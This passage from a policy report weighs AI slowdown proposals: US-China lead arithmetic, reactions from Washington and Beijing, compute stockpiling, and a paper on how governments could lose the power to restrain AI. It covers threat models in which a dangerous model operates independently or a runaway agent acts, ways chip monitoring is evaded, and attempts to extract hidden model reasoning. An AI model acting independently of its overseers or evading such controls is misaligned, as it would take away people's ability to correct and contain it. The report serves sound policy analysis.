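time until overtaken = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

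In the table, a speed of 1 means the present rate of progress, and the lead is assumed to be six months. The last column assumes that Chinese developers lose half as much speed as American ones, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure of one year for a complete halt. The rows for waiting periods use the earlier example, in which research with the older model goes two thirds as fast.

| US rule | US speed | China unaffected | China loses half as much speed |
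|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait (140-day cycle) | 0.86 | 42 months | 84 months |
| 90-day wait (150-day cycle) | 0.80 | 30 months | 60 months |
| Any rule that halves progress | 0.50 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete halt | 0 | 6 months | 12 months |

At the present pace of self-improvement, Amodei's proposed wait would therefore leave the US ahead for years. If a new model were much better at research than the last, the same wait would slow American companies far more, and the US would lose its lead sooner.

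One reply is that Chinese developers may soon have less to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If the safeguards hold, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but a US slowdown will also slow them less. ChinaTalk doubts the safeguards will hold completely. A grey market resells access to Claude, and a customer who uses a model for programming has to see the actions it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

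Another reply is that Chinese companies make better use of scarce chips and could advance on their own. They have found important efficiency gains, but ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to make such discoveries faster than those with more.

The kind of slowdown also affects how much Chinese developers can copy from US models. If US companies keep improving their models but delay releasing them, Chinese developers can't learn from the newest outputs, so the true gap may hold or even widen. A waiting period that applies only inside the company has the opposite effect, since outsiders can still learn from the new model.

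### Whether losing the lead would be worse

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei largely asserts, rather than shows, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, there is no reason to assume the US would still control it.

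The best answer to Bauschard is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. But people who expect that also have the most reason to fear an uncontrolled American AI, while people who doubt it have less reason to slow down or to worry about losing a few months.

Racing may not preserve the US lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so China might steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it. Slowing capabilities while improving security could give the US a larger lead at the level of AI capability where a lead matters most.

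The group also expects that the US would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That would require the government to know how good China's unreleased models were, and American companies would need time to restart. The group therefore thinks the US could gain at most about a year by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades.

The AI race looks much the same from China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translated post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his programming skills within a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would continue developing their models if he stopped.

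### What Washington and Beijing say

Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects a pause, partly because, he writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." In his September essay, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

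The argument that the US should get ahead before slowing down has no obvious stopping point. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She warns that the argument could become a permanent reason not to slow down. She also examines several supposed Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

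Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

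Chinese state media treated Amodei's plan as containment. The Global Times described it as an attempt to "curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In a commentary quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" and called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. Neither newspaper proposed slowing Chinese development in return, and Xi's call for human control of AI included no limit on its development.

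The US and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later the two presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI".

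A hotline between the US and China could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit anyone's computing power. In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer the hotline. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

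Trade disputes continue alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

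### Chips that pile up during a slowdown

Even a rule that everyone obeys can build up what the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", chips that developers could switch to research all at once when the rule ends. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses half of them to develop new models. A one-year cap then limits development to 50,000 chips while the company's fleet doubles to two million.

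| | Chips developing new models |
|---|---|
| Before the cap | 500,000 |
| During the cap | 50,000 |
| Day after the cap, with half the fleet | 1,000,000 |
| Day after the cap, with the whole fleet | 2,000,000 |

With the whole fleet, the company could repeat the capped year's computation in nine days (50,000 × 365 ÷ 2,000,000). Better methods would add to the surge. If methods had become three times as efficient, half the fleet would do six times as much useful work as the company did before the cap.

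When the cap ended, the company would pass through the next levels of capability with more chips than it would have had without the cap, and therefore faster, leaving reviewers less time at each level. It would still be no further ahead than if there had been no cap, since it would have bought the chips anyway and used them all year. A government could reduce the surge by lifting a domestic cap in stages, but an international agreement that collapsed in a crisis would probably end all at once.

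*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for cases where some developers are not bound. The name adapts the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. A country that broke the agreement would have to expect to lose its own data centres, so it could not benefit from the compute it had stored up. The group considers this deterrent less important for purely domestic pacing, which it expects to be short-lived.

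The threat works only if both governments believe it, and carrying it out would also cut off everyone who relied on AI services. A false alarm could do as much harm as a real violation.

Undeclared chips would make it weaker still. Suppose two countries each declare ten million chips, and one of them hides another 200,000. While the agreement lasts, the hidden chips add only 2% to that country's total. If each side then destroyed the other's declared chips, the honest country would have none left, while the cheating country would have ten times as many as the illustrative 20,000-chip cluster, enough to finish the 145-day run in about two weeks.

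### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. It focuses on keeping MIRI's proposed cap on training possible and lists 15 developments that could defeat the cap.

| What could go wrong | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
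| They lose track of the hardware | Smuggled chips, secret stockpiles, chips at military sites | Difficult |
| Limits on training stop working | More efficient methods; training spread over small clusters | Almost impossible for methods, difficult for scattered training |
| Someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model | A developer trains it, releases it or lets it operate independently | Almost impossible |
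| Restraint becomes politically impossible | Dependence on AI; states that refuse inspections | Difficult for dependence; refusal is reversible |

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processing units, but a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. Inspectors therefore have to watch the large sites before the model exists, and once it does, they may have to watch every small cluster too.

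Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation. The parameters of the leading freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training, so even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to its rivals.

These problems also make one another worse. A thousand untracked chips are a minor concern while training a dangerous model takes far more, but they become a serious one as training methods improve and fewer chips are needed. Governments can respond by lowering the compute limits, but this brings more sites under inspection and makes other states more likely to refuse to join. The prospect of a ban gives governments a reason to stockpile chips before it starts.

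Barnett bases the claim that the window is closing on trends that others have documented. Smugglers and legitimate sellers are spreading chips to more countries, researchers keep publishing better methods for training across scattered sites, and reaching a given capability takes less compute each year. AI companies are also trying to automate research, and if they succeed, tracking only human researchers would be useless.

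This evidence shows the direction of change more clearly than it shows how soon governments need to act. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first that governments could not contain. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same uncertainty would support that conclusion at almost any date.

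His recommendations are milder than a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require location verification for new ones, keep chip production concentrated and fund better monitoring. They would also share information with rival states about data centres and AI capabilities. Lasting international restraint would also need a credible threat against violators, including a military one in extreme cases.

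Some of this advice conflicts with the aim of staying ahead of China. Barnett wants small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, because large data centres are easier for inspectors to find. Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such sites. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad is easier to watch than one that smuggles them home, but renting also helps it catch up.

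### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

Steering small buyers towards rented chips would also give more power to the companies that own the data centres. Critics make a similar complaint about pacing in general. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams will write the rules and then shut others out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it. Karpf supports regulation but objects to letting the industry design it.

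Amodei replies that the law would apply only to frontier companies, not smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This answers the objection for start-ups that build products on existing models, but less fully for those that want to compete with Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the proposal as covering developers at or near the frontier, so a challenger would take on the cost of audits and embedded evaluators just as it began to catch up.

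Whether a rule favours incumbents depends on what it limits. A freeze on new data centres protects whoever already has the most chips. Percentage floors also favour the leaders, because 5% of a large fleet is more than 5% of a small one. A cap on the size of training runs helps smaller companies, because the leaders have to stop at the ceiling and the others can catch up. A waiting period could also help challengers if the law measured "significantly greater capabilities" against the best existing model. If it compared each model with the company's previous one, a challenger would have to wait after every large step towards the frontier.

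Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Exempting small companies does not address that complaint. Fixed rules, with appeals to a court, would protect challengers better than case-by-case approval.
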